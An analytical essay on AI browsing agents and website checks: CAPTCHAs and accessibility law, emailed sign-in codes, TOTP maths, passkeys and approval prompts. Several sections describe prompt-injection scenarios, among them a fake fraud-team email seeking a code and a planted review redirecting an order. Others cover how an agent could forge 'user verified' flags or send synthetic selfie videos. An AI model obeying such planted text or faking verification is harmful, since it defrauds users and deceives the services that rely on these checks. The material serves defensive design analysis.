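When the check's purpose is unclear, it is safest for the agent to let the user tick the box. The tick is then true, and it takes the user only a few seconds. This also preserves most of the limit on volume, because someone who wants a thousand visits has to tick a thousand boxes. In the July 2025 case, the agent had written down what the check was for, and its user was watching and could have ticked the box with one click.

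Handing the box to the user does not help if the website explicitly bans agents. The user's tick is true, but it lets in an agent that the site has refused, and the agent then passes as human for the rest of the visit. In that case the agent should stop at the box and tell the user why.

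## Disabled users who need help with a CAPTCHA

Handing a check over to the user works only if the user can complete it. A blind traveller cannot pick out the squares with traffic lights in an airline's picture grid. Their agent quite possibly can, since the best models now solve most common puzzles. If the agent has to stop there, the airline loses a real customer who wants one seat. This is the strongest case for letting agents complete such checks.

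### How CAPTCHAs shut people out

WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* covers 1,539 responses from December 2023 and January 2024. Respondents ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic of 12 common web obstacles, "by a notable margin". The order of the obstacles has hardly changed in 14 years. Respondents with disabilities were twice as likely as the others to pick CAPTCHAs. WebAIM did not control the sample, and its question described CAPTCHAs as images of text, which is an older design. The ranking is good evidence that CAPTCHAs frustrate users, but it does not measure how often users fail them.

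*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) lists the results of an earlier study with 162 participants, some of them blind. Distorted text CAPTCHAs took 9.9 seconds on average, with 80% accuracy. Blind participants averaged 50.9 seconds on audio CAPTCHAs, and accuracy on audio was between 39% and 43%. If failed tries take as long as successful ones and each try is independent, solving a text CAPTCHA takes about 12 seconds on average, and solving an audio CAPTCHA takes a blind user about two minutes. These figures are old and audio CAPTCHAs have changed since, so they are only a rough guide to today's.

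*Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (Sajka, White and Cooper, 2021), a draft note from the web standards body W3C, explains why audio is a poor substitute for a visual CAPTCHA. Software recognises clear speech easily, so designers distort the recording and add background noise. A sighted person can keep looking at a picture, but a sound is gone once it has played, and asking for a repeat often brings up a new recording. The screen reader may also talk over the recording. In one experiment, blind users did better when the controls prevented this.

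The distortion doesn't keep software out either. Sajka and colleagues cite a University of Maryland study in which software using Google's own speech recognition solved Google's audio CAPTCHA 90% of the time. People in the older study were about half as accurate, although the two studies tested different CAPTCHAs. Google's system has also begun to withhold the audio from some visitors, with a message that their computer or network may be sending automated queries, which leaves the blind visitors among them with no puzzle they can try.

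CAPTCHAs that use distorted letters are hard for people with dyslexia, and those that use sums are hard for people with dyscalculia. Someone who is both deaf and blind can use neither a visual CAPTCHA nor an audio one. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from July and August 2026, 115 of 1,780 respondents reported both blindness and some degree of hearing loss.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, whose puzzles stopped nearly every agent, concedes that CAPTCHAs may disproportionately affect users with disabilities. A blind user who might have used an agent to get past a CAPTCHA can't do so if the puzzle defeats agents.

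### What the accessibility guidelines require

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's list of testable criteria for websites, normally require a text description of every meaningful image. They make an exception for CAPTCHAs because a full description would give away the answer. The site must instead describe what the CAPTCHA is for and offer a version that uses another sense. A visual CAPTCHA with an audio alternative satisfies this rule, even if the audio is poor.

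WCAG 2.2, which W3C adopted in 2023, added success criterion 3.3.8, on logins. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains that no step of a login may depend on a "cognitive function test", meaning a task that requires the user to remember, manipulate or transcribe information. Such tests include recalling a password, retyping a code, doing a sum and solving a puzzle. Typing one's own name, email address or phone number does not count, because these stay the same from site to site.

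A login may include such a test if at least one of four things is true:

- The site offers another way to sign in that involves no such test.
- Some mechanism helps the user complete the test.
- The test consists of recognising objects.
- The test consists of identifying a picture, or other non-text content, that the user gave the site earlier.

Password managers and pasted codes come under the second. Some people with cognitive disabilities cannot memorise a password or copy six digits from one screen to another, and software can do both for them. Unless it offers another method, a site fails the criterion if it blocks pasting or if it splits the code into six boxes and accepts only one pasted digit.

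WCAG criterion 3.3.8 conflicts with part of the reasoning behind one-time codes. NIST treats copying a code by hand as a sign that the user is present, but 3.3.8 does not let a site require it. A site that meets the criterion by letting browsers fill in codes loses that evidence for all its customers.

WCAG criterion 3.3.8 does little for the blind traveller. It covers signing in to an existing account, so it doesn't apply to a CAPTCHA in front of a fare search. Even at a login, it allows a CAPTCHA in which the user picks out traffic lights from a grid of images, because it makes an exception for object recognition. The stricter criterion 3.3.9 removes that exception, according to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)*, but laws that adopt WCAG usually require only Level AA. Criterion 3.3.8 was written mainly for people with cognitive disabilities.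 A blind user depends more on the older WCAG rule that a CAPTCHA must have an alternative that uses a different sense.

### Where the law makes this binding

Websites have to follow WCAG only where a law or contract requires it. The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive, has applied since 28 June 2025 to online shops, consumer banking and passenger airlines' websites, among other services. It requires identification, security and payment functions to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, which are WCAG's four principles. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover are exempt. The Act doesn't mention CAPTCHAs, but a shop that offers only a visual CAPTCHA would struggle to argue that its security check is perceivable to blind customers.

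It is less clear whether the Act requires 3.3.8 in particular, because the Act sets these broad requirements and leaves the detail to technical standards. The usual reference is the European standard EN 301 549. Its March 2021 version adopts WCAG 2.1, which does not include 3.3.8. A company that follows that version must offer an alternative CAPTCHA that uses a different sense, but may still make customers retype codes.

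In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers the federal government's own technology, and its rules adopt the older WCAG 2.0. The UK goes further. Since October 2024, the government has checked public bodies' websites against WCAG 2.2 at level AA, which includes criterion 3.3.8.

These laws put the duty on the service, and none of them gives a customer an express right to have an AI agent solve a CAPTCHA.

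### The agent as assistive technology

The argument for letting the agent help is that a visual CAPTCHA tests whether a visitor can see, when the airline wants to know whether the visitor is human. A blind person who fails it has given no evidence of being a bot. Websites already accept screen readers, and nobody accuses the people who use them of sending software in their place. If the agent does only what the user's eyes would have done, the airline is still admitting a human customer, as it intended.

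*Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) cites 2007 research which found that inaccessible security checks, especially CAPTCHAs, pushed blind users into workarounds that brought new risks. The obvious workaround is to ask a sighted neighbour, and few website owners would object. But the neighbour has to be at home and may see the user's account. An agent is available at any hour, although it may also see the account.

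Apple's Safari team wrote that "an agent acting on a user's behalf is, in effect, assistive technology", in a statement quoted by Grigsby (2026) in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. On this view, a site should not single the agent out for different treatment. The team was opposing WebMCP, a proposal for web pages to describe their functions to agents, and wanted developers to improve the shared code that screen readers also use. The quoted passage does not discuss CAPTCHAs.

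W3C defines assistive technology more narrowly, as technology that specifically targets disabled people and meets needs that mainstream software does not. A general-purpose agent looks more like a browser, and *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) classes both as "web user agents". W3C adds that the line between assistive and mainstream technology is not absolute, and the way people use agents already blurs it. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 60.1% of respondents used AI to describe images and 40.6% used it for guidance with online tasks.

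The harder objection is that an agent that solves a CAPTCHA makes the judgement being tested, whereas a screen reader presents the page and leaves the judgement to the user. Criterion 3.3.8 doesn't settle this in the agent's favour, although it accepts software that completes a memory test for the user and its definition of a "mechanism" includes assistive technology. Unlike a password, which proves knowledge of a secret even if a password manager types it, a puzzle proves something about the user only if the user solves it. A site also couldn't meet the criterion by assuming that its visitors have agents to solve its puzzles, because those puzzles would no longer keep software out.

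Describing a picture grid is almost the same as solving it, because a description such as "the third square shows a traffic light" also gives the answer. A blind user could have software describe each square and then choose the squares personally. A person would still take part in every puzzle, as happens when an agent hands the CAPTCHA to the user. This approach needs no proof of disability, because a sighted user gains nothing from it. It would work less well for sliders and rotation puzzles, and a slow description might exceed the time limit.

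Agents are also less dependable than screen readers. *Are We There Yet?* (Ashok, 2026) reports a study in which eight blind people used an agent on their computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, carried out 52.5% of them. Newer models probably do better, and the study covered desktop programs, not CAPTCHAs. But the agents did not always stop at the right point, which would matter at any check. Unlike a screen reader, which may confuse the user by misreading a button, an agent can press the wrong one.

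### Telling one agent from another

An airline cannot tell which agents are helping blind travellers. An agent helping a blind traveller and one hoarding seats for a reseller may send the same clicks from the same kind of browser. If the airline let through any agent that claimed to help a disabled person, the reseller's agent would make the same claim.

Asking for proof of disability would solve the problem, but it has serious drawbacks. Sajka and colleagues discuss proposals for a register of disabled people who cannot pass other checks. They report that disabled people and the organisations that serve them usually oppose such schemes strongly because of the stigma and the loss of privacy. For example, a blind person would have to disclose a disability to search for a flight, while everyone else stayed anonymous.

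But the reply is weaker than it seems, because abusive operators can already buy CAPTCHA solutions for a fraction of a cent each. A rule that agents must stop at every CAPTCHA therefore mostly affects people who obey it. The company that runs an agent can also see how many CAPTCHAs each user's agent has met that day, which the airline cannot. It could let each user's agent solve a few a day but not a thousand, without asking anyone about their eyesight.

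### Checks without a puzzle

The other reply is that the website should never have shown the blind traveller a CAPTCHA. Disabled users seem to agree with the principle. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 83.9% of respondents said that better websites would do more for accessibility than better assistive technology. The NZ Government tells web teams to avoid CAPTCHAs where possible, as does the Irish guidance *Where possible, avoid the use of CAPTCHAs* on universaldesign.ie.

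Sajka and colleagues list several replacements for CAPTCHAs. One is a honeypot, a form field that people are meant to leave empty and that simple bots fill in. Hilton, the hotel company, labeled one "This field is for robots only. Please leave blank." A site can also filter spam after it arrives, or limit a new account to a few searches a day. It can make suspicious browsers do a demanding calculation, during which the user only has to wait. With Privacy Pass, a user who solves one CAPTCHA gets a supply of anonymous tokens that answer later challenges in the background.

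These methods also have drawbacks. An agent that reads Hilton's label will leave the field blank. Silent scoring requires no effort from the user but collects personal data, and it can misjudge people who browse in unusual ways. Sajka and colleagues found reports that Google's "I'm not a robot" box showed a visual puzzle when visitors used a keyboard instead of a mouse, as many disabled people do. They saw no direct accessibility problem in the calculations beyond slowness on old hardware. But a participant in an April meeting minuted by W3C (2026) listed such "effort checks" alongside CAPTCHAs as barriers to disabled people.

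### Which reply holds for which check

Sites should remove CAPTCHAs from their login pages so that disabled users don't need an agent to get past them. The service already asks for a password or passkey, and it can limit wrong guesses on each account without testing anyone's sight. Blind users also have usable alternatives. In a study of 325 blind and low-vision people cited in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, participants rated fingerprints the most accessible way to sign in.

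The CAPTCHA on a fare search is there to limit bulk traffic. The puzzle-free reply is right about what the airline should build, but it doesn't help a traveller who faces an image grid now. The first reply is weak here because one blind customer's search adds no more load than anyone else's. Software should describe the squares if that is enough. If it isn't, the agent may solve the puzzle at the user's request, within a low daily limit. If the airline bars agents altogether, users can still browse the site themselves with a description tool, which is hard to distinguish from the image descriptions that screen reader users already rely on.

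The first reply is strongest where a single false pass does harm, as in a poll or a sign-up offer limited to one per person. If an agent passes the CAPTCHA in such a case, the service has no reason to believe that a new person has arrived. But a CAPTCHA cannot count people properly even when everyone solves it themselves, since one sighted person can solve ten. The service needs another way to count people, such as verified accounts, and a staffed phone line or email address for anyone who cannot use that method.

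One-time codes and fingerprint prompts need a different answer, because blindness alone doesn't stop someone from completing them: a screen reader can read out a code, and a blind person can touch a sensor. Someone who cannot retype a code needs software to copy it, which WCAG 3.3.8 already supports. The screen around the check is more often the difficulty. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) records a July meeting of the technical architecture group where a member asked what happens when an agent using WebMCP meets an authentication prompt, and nobody had a settled answer. Accessibility.build's *W3C’s AI Era Paper* (2026) criticises Le Hegaret's proposals on consent and handover as written without considering disabled people.

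If an agent hands over a remote browser that reaches the user only as an image, a blind user can't take control of it. The developer has to send the page in a form that a screen reader can use. If the page asks the user to approve a payment, the payee and amount have to be in text. If the agent approved the payment itself, the user would lose the chance to refuse it.

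## Agents that read sign-in codes from the user's email

Someone who finds it hard to retype a six-digit code has a good reason to let software copy it. In autumn 2026, several companies began offering this to everyone as a convenience.

An early version of OpenAI's cloud browser for ChatGPT accepted no credentials, so a task stopped if the site required a login. A later version let users type a password into the remote browser. Notebookcheck pointed out that the signed-in session then remains somewhere the user cannot see, even while their laptop is shut. Dots arrived on 29 September and gained the use of emailed codes on 8 November. They gained saved passwords on 2 December, when OpenAI also brought Dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. These changes reduced the user's part in a sign-in from typing everything to approving a request.

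### Four ways to handle the code

James Sun, of OpenAI's product team, announced the November change on social media. It lets users choose between "allow once" and "always allow". According to 字母榜, the feature covers only codes sent to a mailbox the user has connected, so the user may still have to step in when a site texts the code. Dots can exchange texts with their users, but this doesn't give them access to the users' other text conversations, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

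Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI, can read sign-in codes from a connected Gmail or Outlook mailbox, according to 字母榜. It can also have its own email address, which it can use to receive mail and open accounts. In October, a user had it sign up for three AI services from that address. Perplexity's sign-up worked. Anthropic's email for Claude contained a button instead of a code, and the bot could not get the link behind it. The ChatGPT sign-up also worked, but the account stopped working within half an hour, for unknown reasons. One user's test is weak evidence of how reliable the bot is, but it illustrates that an emailed code at sign-up shows only that something can receive mail at the address.

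Meta was more cautious with its agent, Muse. According to 字母榜, Meta said at launch that Muse's email connector filtered out one-time codes, password-reset links and sign-in links so that the agent could not use them to enter the user's other accounts. Muse can also have a dedicated email address, which lets a user send it particular messages without giving it access to the whole inbox, as Bell (2026) notes in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*.

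The password manager 1Password signs an agent in without showing it the password or one-time code. Dent (2026), in *1Password will let you hand your data security over*, reported the launch of its agent service on 22 October. According to 1Password, an agent at a sign-in form first identifies itself with a digital key. The user sees which login the agent is requesting and why, and approves or refuses. 1Password then enters the password or code directly into the form and removes it once the site accepts the login. The agent is told only that it is signed in. How often the user must approve varies by agent.

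1Password says it works with or is adding agents including Muse, Grok Bot, Claude and OpenAI's dots, so a user can combine it with any of the other designs. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots can also sign in with ChatGPT's own Password Manager.

### How a service makes and checks a code

An emailed code is a random number, so the service just compares the digits someone types with the ones it sent. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker who gets five guesses has a 1 in 200,000 chance of getting it right.

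An authenticator app produces codes without receiving any message. When the user sets it up, the service and the app agree on a secret K, usually through a QR code that the user scans. After that, each side can calculate the current code on its own:

T = ⌊t / 30⌋

code = Truncate(HMAC(K, T)) mod 1,000,000

Here t is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so T goes up by one every 30 seconds. HMAC is a keyed hash, which mixes K and T into a string of bytes (20 in the standard version). Someone who doesn't know K can't predict the string or work out K from it. The Truncate step uses the last four bits of the string to choose a starting position, reads four bytes from there and drops the first bit. That leaves a number of up to about 2.1 billion, and its last six digits are the code.

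The standard for these codes includes a test secret. With that secret, at 59 seconds past the start of 1970, T is 1, the truncated number is 1,094,287,082 and the code is 287082. One second later, T is 2 and the code is 359152. The service does the same calculation and compares the results. It often accepts the code from a neighbouring interval too, because clocks drift.

Someone who sees one of these codes has a minute or so to use it, but someone who copies K can generate every future code. An agent that can read the user's email gets neither, because no email contains them. But many people keep K in their password manager with the password for the same account, so both factors depend on one vault even when no agent is involved.

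### How two factors become one

Suppose the traveller's frequent-flyer account requires a password and an emailed code. The current US federal guidelines, NIST SP 800-63B-4, do not count this as two-factor sign-in because they prohibit emailed codes. The airline does not have to follow them, though, and the emailed code still stops a thief who has only a leaked airline password.

An agent can remove that protection in four steps:

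1. The user connects the mailbox. Opening it may normally take a password and a second factor, but the agent now has lasting permission to read messages, and the mail provider doesn't repeat those checks each time.
2. The user saves the airline password where the agent can use it.
3. The agent enters the password. The airline doesn't recognise the browser, which runs on the AI company's computers, and emails a code.
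4. The agent finds the code and enters it.

The airline has now recorded two successful checks, and the agent supplied the answer to both. Many services send a code because a sign-in comes from an unfamiliar computer. The agent's sign-in did come from one, but the airline stops treating it as suspicious once the agent enters the code.

Some made-up numbers show what this does to the risk. Let p be the chance that thieves get the password, m the chance that they get into the mailbox, and g the chance that someone takes control of the agent. If these are independent, the chance of a break-in rises from pm to

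1 − (1 − pm)(1 − g), or roughly pm + g.

If p and m are each one in 100, the old risk is one in 10,000. If g is one in 1,000, the new risk is about 11 in 10,000. The agent accounts for nearly all of the new risk, even though it is only a tenth as likely to be captured as the password.

Dots could already use emailed codes, and on 2 December they gained the last capability they needed, which was using saved passwords. The user has to approve each saved login, which keeps a person involved and lowers g. However, the airline cannot see that approval, so it has no more evidence of a person than if the dot had acted alone.

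On many sites, anyone who controls the user's mailbox can get into the account without knowing anything the user knows. They can click "forgot password", open the emailed link, choose a new password and then collect the sign-in code. It therefore makes sense for Meta's filter to keep reset links, as well as codes, from reaching the agent. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI instead requires the user to take over for password changes, which limits what a dot does with a reset link after receiving it.

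The ChatGPT account that runs the agent also needs better protection than before, because a thief who takes it over may be able to use every account its dot can open. If an approval prompt fails to reach the user's phone, OpenAI offers to email a one-time code instead, so the account's security can again depend on the mailbox. Customers can turn on Advanced Account Security, OpenAI's strictest setting, which accepts only passkeys or physical security keys at sign-in. It turns off passwords, emailed and texted codes, and account recovery by email. Dots read the same kind of emailed code to sign in to other sites. Anyone who gives a dot standing access to a mailbox should probably turn on this setting.

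### One stolen code, four designs

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people, so planted instructions need not look like computer commands.

An attacker might find the user's password for an online shop in an old leak and try to sign in from another computer. The shop then emails the user a code. The attacker also emails the user, posing as the shop's fraud team, and asks for the code to "cancel" the sign-in. People fall for this trick, and an agent that handles the user's email might too.

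With a dot set to "allow once", the user may get a request to use a code when no sign-in is under way, which should look odd, but people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them. A more basic problem is that the permission Sun announced concerns using a code to sign in, and an agent that copies the code into a reply isn't signing in. The permission stops this attack only if it also controls whether the dot can read the code.

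With "always allow", the user gets no approval request and depends on OpenAI's other defences. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before dots act, which might catch the reply, but the company does not promise that its defences catch everything.

Grok Bot has the same weakness if it reads the user's main mailbox. If it has only its own address, the attack fails because the shop sends the code to the user's mailbox, which the bot cannot open. Any accounts the bot opened with its own address remain exposed, but for most people, losing them would matter much less.

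Muse's filter stops the attack if it detects the code in the shop's email, because the agent never receives the code and so cannot pass it on, however persuasive the second email is. The filter could miss a code sent as an image or in an unusually worded email, and a stricter filter would hide some harmless messages, such as those with order numbers.

1Password protects the user's stored passwords. If planted text leads the agent to a fake copy of the shop's login page, the agent has no password to type there, and the user can check the website's address before approving the login. But an agent that uses 1Password can still give away the emailed code if it also reads unfiltered mail, so 1Password works well together with Muse's filter, which protects the mail.

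### After the agent has signed in

None of the four designs helps much once the agent is inside the account. Suppose the user asks the agent to reorder coffee from a shop and approves the login. A product review on the page contains planted instructions to change the delivery address and order a phone. The agent is properly signed in, and nobody has stolen a secret. 1Password acknowledges that a signed-in agent may be able to see information and take actions in the account, and that its behaviour there depends on the agent and the website.

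Safeguards have to apply at the moment the agent acts. A dot should ask before it makes a payment or booking, and it leaves money transfers to the user. According to OpenAI's release notes for 13 November 2026, a user buying through ChatGPT Wallet reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a check such as Face ID or Touch ID. An unwanted phone would be easy to notice during that review.

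The user might not see a changed delivery address, because it isn't among the four details that OpenAI lists. The agent could order the coffee that the user wanted but have it sent to someone else, and the user would still see the right shop, product and price. OpenAI also designed ChatGPT, when working in its cloud browser, to ask the user before taking actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, including one that affects an account. That may cover a new delivery address, but the model has to identify the change as one of these actions. It also has to identify harm that involves no purchase, such as copying the user's order history to an outside page.

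### What "always allow" should cover

Soon after Sun's announcement, a user asked whether "always allow" could apply to one site and account instead of every sign-in. OpenAI already lets users allow or block specific websites in the cloud browser, and advises against the setting that allows all of them. That setting controls which sites the agent may visit, not which codes it may use, but the same reasoning applies to codes.

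Letting a dot read codes for every sign-in is convenient. A user with 20 accounts doesn't want to make 20 decisions, and each extra prompt makes people less likely to read the next one. But a dot stays signed in until the session expires, so it may not need to ask often. If it uses ten accounts and each session lasts two weeks, "allow once" produces about 260 requests a year, or five a week. If a service instead ends sessions after 24 hours, as NIST recommends, a dot that checks one account every morning would have to ask 365 times a year for that account alone. Standing permission therefore saves the most effort on the few accounts that the dot uses daily. Extending it to the others saves little effort and exposes accounts that the user may have forgotten about.

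Limiting the permission to one site is better, but it may still cover several accounts whose codes go to the same mailbox, such as the user's own and one the user manages for a parent. A single Google sign-in can also open mail, files and other websites that accept a Google login. Lists of trusted sites can fail too, because, as OpenAI warns, a link can start at a trusted address and forward the visitor elsewhere. The software should therefore check the address of the page where the code will go, not just the link that led there.

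The most sensible default is to limit the permission to one account on one site, since that is probably what a user has in mind when clicking "always" during an airline login. It would be much safer if the agent could also read and use a code only for a sign-in that it started itself, in its own browser, shortly before the code arrived. This would stop the attack on the shop account, because the attacker started that sign-in.

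Second, the permission should cover only sign-in codes. Services send similar codes to confirm a payment, add a new phone or reset a password, and a user who let the agent read sign-in codes has not agreed to those other uses. The agent can usually tell a code's purpose from the message, and services could help by stating it clearly next to the code. If the purpose is unclear, the agent should ask the user.

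Any standing permission should exclude the mailbox itself, because it can be used to reset the other accounts. It should also exclude the password manager and bank accounts. Some banks forbid customers to share credentials with agents.

Even a narrow permission is only an arrangement between the user and the agent's developer. The airline receives a correct six-digit code, which doesn't show who entered it or what the user allowed. If the airline needs to know that the customer agrees to spend 80,000 points, it should ask before the points are spent, through a channel the agent can't read. A text message would work for a dot today, but only while dots can't access their users' texts.

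## Fingerprint and face checks, and passkeys

An agent can't touch a fingerprint sensor, so a fingerprint prompt on the user's phone seems a good way to ask something that only the user can answer. How well it works depends on what stores the user's key and what the user sees before touching the sensor. Websites mostly use the sensor through passkeys. W3C made WebAuthn Level 3, the latest version of the standard behind passkeys, a Recommendation on 25 August 2026.

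### One sign-in, step by step

When the traveller creates a passkey for the airline's site, their phone generates two linked keys. The airline stores the public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The private key, which makes them, stays with the authenticator, W3C's name for the device or software that holds it. A later sign-in goes like this:

1. The airline's server sends the browser a challenge, a random value of at least 16 bytes that it accepts only once.
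2. The browser records the challenge together with the address of the site that asked. It passes the site's name and a hash (a short digest) of that record to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator looks for a passkey that belongs to the site. On a lookalike such as g00gle.com it refuses to sign, as *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) explains.
4. The phone asks for a fingerprint and compares it with the one it has stored.
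5. If the two match, the authenticator signs, and the browser sends the result to the airline.
6. The airline checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the address are the right ones.

The signature covers two pieces of data, joined end to end:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The client data is the browser's record from step 2. The authenticator data is usually 37 bytes long in a sign-in. It contains a 32-byte hash of the site's name, a four-byte counter that helps detect copied keys, and one byte of single-bit flags, including "user present" and "user verified".

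In one of W3C's worked examples, the flag byte of a sign-in is 00011001. The last bit is 1, so the authenticator reports that a user was present. The third bit from the right is 0, so the authenticator does not report that it verified the user. The two 1s in the middle mean that the key can move to other devices and is backed up. If the phone had matched a fingerprint, the byte would have been 00011101, and that one changed bit is all the airline would have learned about the fingerprint.

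W3C designed it this way for privacy. The airline never has the fingerprints, so a break-in there can't expose them. But the airline also can't check the match itself and has to rely on a signed claim that one took place. That claim doesn't show whether the user gave a fingerprint or a PIN, because both set the same bit. Nor does it show whose finger matched, and several members of a family may have enrolled theirs on one tablet.

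A service can require user verification, prefer it or discourage it. The default, "preferred", lets a sign-in go ahead without a match. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators*, an appendix to the guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues, tells US agencies to check the user-verification bit every time. If it is 0, they must count the passkey as one factor instead of two.

### What an agent can do at the prompt

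An agent can click "sign in with a passkey" and make the prompt appear. As Copes describes in *How AI agents can log in without seeing your passwords*, the agent then usually pauses, the person unlocks the passkey, and the agent carries on. A job that runs overnight stops at the prompt. Some people get around this by signing in themselves and letting the agent reuse the session until it expires.

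The phone, rather than the signed message, stops the agent, because the message doesn't prove that anyone scanned a finger. Any software that holds the private key can set the message's "verified" bit to 1 and sign it. W3C's standard defines a software authenticator for testing websites, which developers can set to report every user as verified. A developer could build a similar tool for an agent, but it wouldn't work with the airline unless it had a key that the airline accepts.

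An agent could get a passkey if the user copied one into software that the agent controls. An agent that is already signed in could also register a new passkey of its own, if the airline lets any signed-in session do so. Either way, the agent could then report "user verified" at every sign-in with nobody there. W3C tells services to distrust the "user verified" flag when an existing passkey sets it for the first time, but a passkey that set it at registration is trusted from the start. An airline should therefore ask for an existing passkey before it accepts a new one, and tell the customer about the new one through another channel.

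In ordinary products, too, "verified" may not mean that the user has just passed a check. In a public comment on NIST's August 2024 draft, Saxe pointed out that popular synced passkeys set the bit even when the user's unlock was cached some time earlier. Grant, commenting on NIST's drafts for the FIDO Alliance, noted that people can sometimes use a synced key on another device without any user verification. The products may have changed since. But if a password manager still accepts a fingerprint check from nine o'clock, an agent that controls the whole screen at ten may need only a click to use the passkey.

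A cached unlock lets a sign-in proceed without the user taking part, which undermines one of NIST's arguments. Its appendix treats the fingerprint or PIN step as evidence that the user intends to sign in, because it says the sign-in can't proceed "without the user's active participation". Password managers can fix this by requiring a new fingerprint check whenever an agent is at work. 1Password offers partial protection. According to Copes, its browser extension hides its suggestions and pop-up in any tab that a compatible agent controls, and its sign-in feature for agents doesn't support passkeys at all.

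### What attestation adds, and what syncing takes away

Attestation lets a service find out what kind of authenticator a user has. When the user registers a passkey, the authenticator can sign the new public key with a second key that its manufacturer installed. The airline can then look up the model and see how it protects keys. If that model sets the "verified" bit only after a real match, the airline has the manufacturer's assurance that the bit is accurate, in addition to the signature. Without an attestation statement, W3C says, the authenticator "provides no guarantees about its operation". An agent's home-made authenticator could not produce a phone manufacturer's statement unless someone had stolen the manufacturer's key.

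Most consumers have synced passkeys, which a provider copies to all of a user's devices so that losing a phone doesn't lock them out. Copying weakens attestation because the attestation describes the device that created the key, and a different device may now be using it. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) adds that a key copied between devices can't stay isolated in secure hardware, so malware has a better chance of stealing it from memory. Attackers can also target the user's account with the provider. Google asks for a PIN or the screen lock of an existing Android device before it syncs passkeys to a new one, but some providers ask only for a master password, which opens both the account and the passkeys in it.

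People can also share synced passkeys on purpose, and some providers encourage it. NIST advises agencies that deal with the public to assume that any syncable passkey may have more than one user. It bars synced passkeys from its highest level of assurance.

A service could reject every passkey that lacks attestation. NIST advises public-facing services against this, because few consumer products offer attestation and the customers turned away would fall back on texted codes, which a fake website can collect. An airline should probably follow that advice, since phishing is common and few customers so far have agents with their own authenticators, but it should treat "user verified" as likely rather than certain. A bank could accept synced passkeys for viewing a balance and require an attested key that never leaves one device for large transfers.

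### Face checks that send video to the service

In some face checks, the service does the matching instead of relying on a flag from the customer's phone. A bank, for example, may ask for a short selfie video when it opens an account or restores access for someone who has lost a phone. The bank or its contractor compares the face with the photo on an identity document and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. The check depends on the video being real.

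An agent with a few photos of its user might be able to produce a synthetic video. If it sent one to a bank, it would be impersonating the user, even if the user had consented to the use of their likeness, because it would be falsely telling the bank that the user was in front of a camera at that moment. The bank also can't distinguish a video made with the customer's consent from one made by a thief, so if it allowed customers to use synthetic videos, it would let thieves in too. Emailed codes are different, because an agent that copies one with permission is submitting the real code.

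Standards exist for testing defences against such images. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers fakes shown to the camera, such as a printed photo, a mask or a video on another screen. Testers measure the share of attacks that get through and the share of genuine people the system rejects. CEN/TS 18099, a European specification from 2024, covers images that replace the camera's picture inside the software. A laboratory can only try the attacks it knows about, so a good result is weaker evidence of protection against new ones.

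General-purpose detectors have done badly on unfamiliar fakes. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, the best score was 82.56% on the public test clips but 65.18% on clips that no entrant had seen. Guessing would have scored about 50%. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on material that circulated in 2024, and the scores for video were about 50% lower than on older test sets. Neither test used a bank's selfie check, which can also use data from the phone or ask the customer to move, so the results don't establish a bank's error rate. Both tests also predate the current generation of video models.

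Even a much better detector would turn away many real customers. Suppose it misses 5% of synthetic videos and wrongly rejects 2% of real people, and one video in 1,000 is synthetic. Out of 100,000 checks, it would stop 95 of the 100 fakes and reject 1,998 real customers, about 21 for every fake it stopped. A bank couldn't treat a rejection as proof of fraud, and would need staff or a branch to deal with the people it turned away.

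Agents should always hand fingerprint, face and passkey checks to the user. Most people rarely encounter these checks, and each takes under a minute, so delegating them would save very little time.

### When the agent asks and the person approves

The usual compromise lets the agent do the work but leaves the decision to a person. For example, the agent fills in a booking and stops, and the user approves the request on their phone with a fingerprint. The practitioner blog embesozzi describes such a system for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. When the agent attempts a sensitive operation, it pauses until the user approves that one operation with a passkey that stays on a single device.

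Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, designed its YubiKey 5.8 for the same purpose. Tech Times describes the result as cryptographic proof that a physically present human signed off on a specific action. The signature can prove which action the key signed, and a touch is good evidence that somebody was there. But a YubiKey has no screen, so the person either reads about the action on a computer that the agent may be operating or doesn't read about it at all.

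Research on security warnings gives reason to worry that people won't read prompts carefully before approving them. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned the brains of people looking at warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, and kept falling after that. Warnings held attention better when their appearance changed. In *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of online survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

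People do heed some warnings, though. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 10% of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. A warning's design and frequency seem to matter a great deal. None of these studies covered approvals for agents, where the user has usually asked for the task and expects a prompt. That expectation might make people even quicker to approve.

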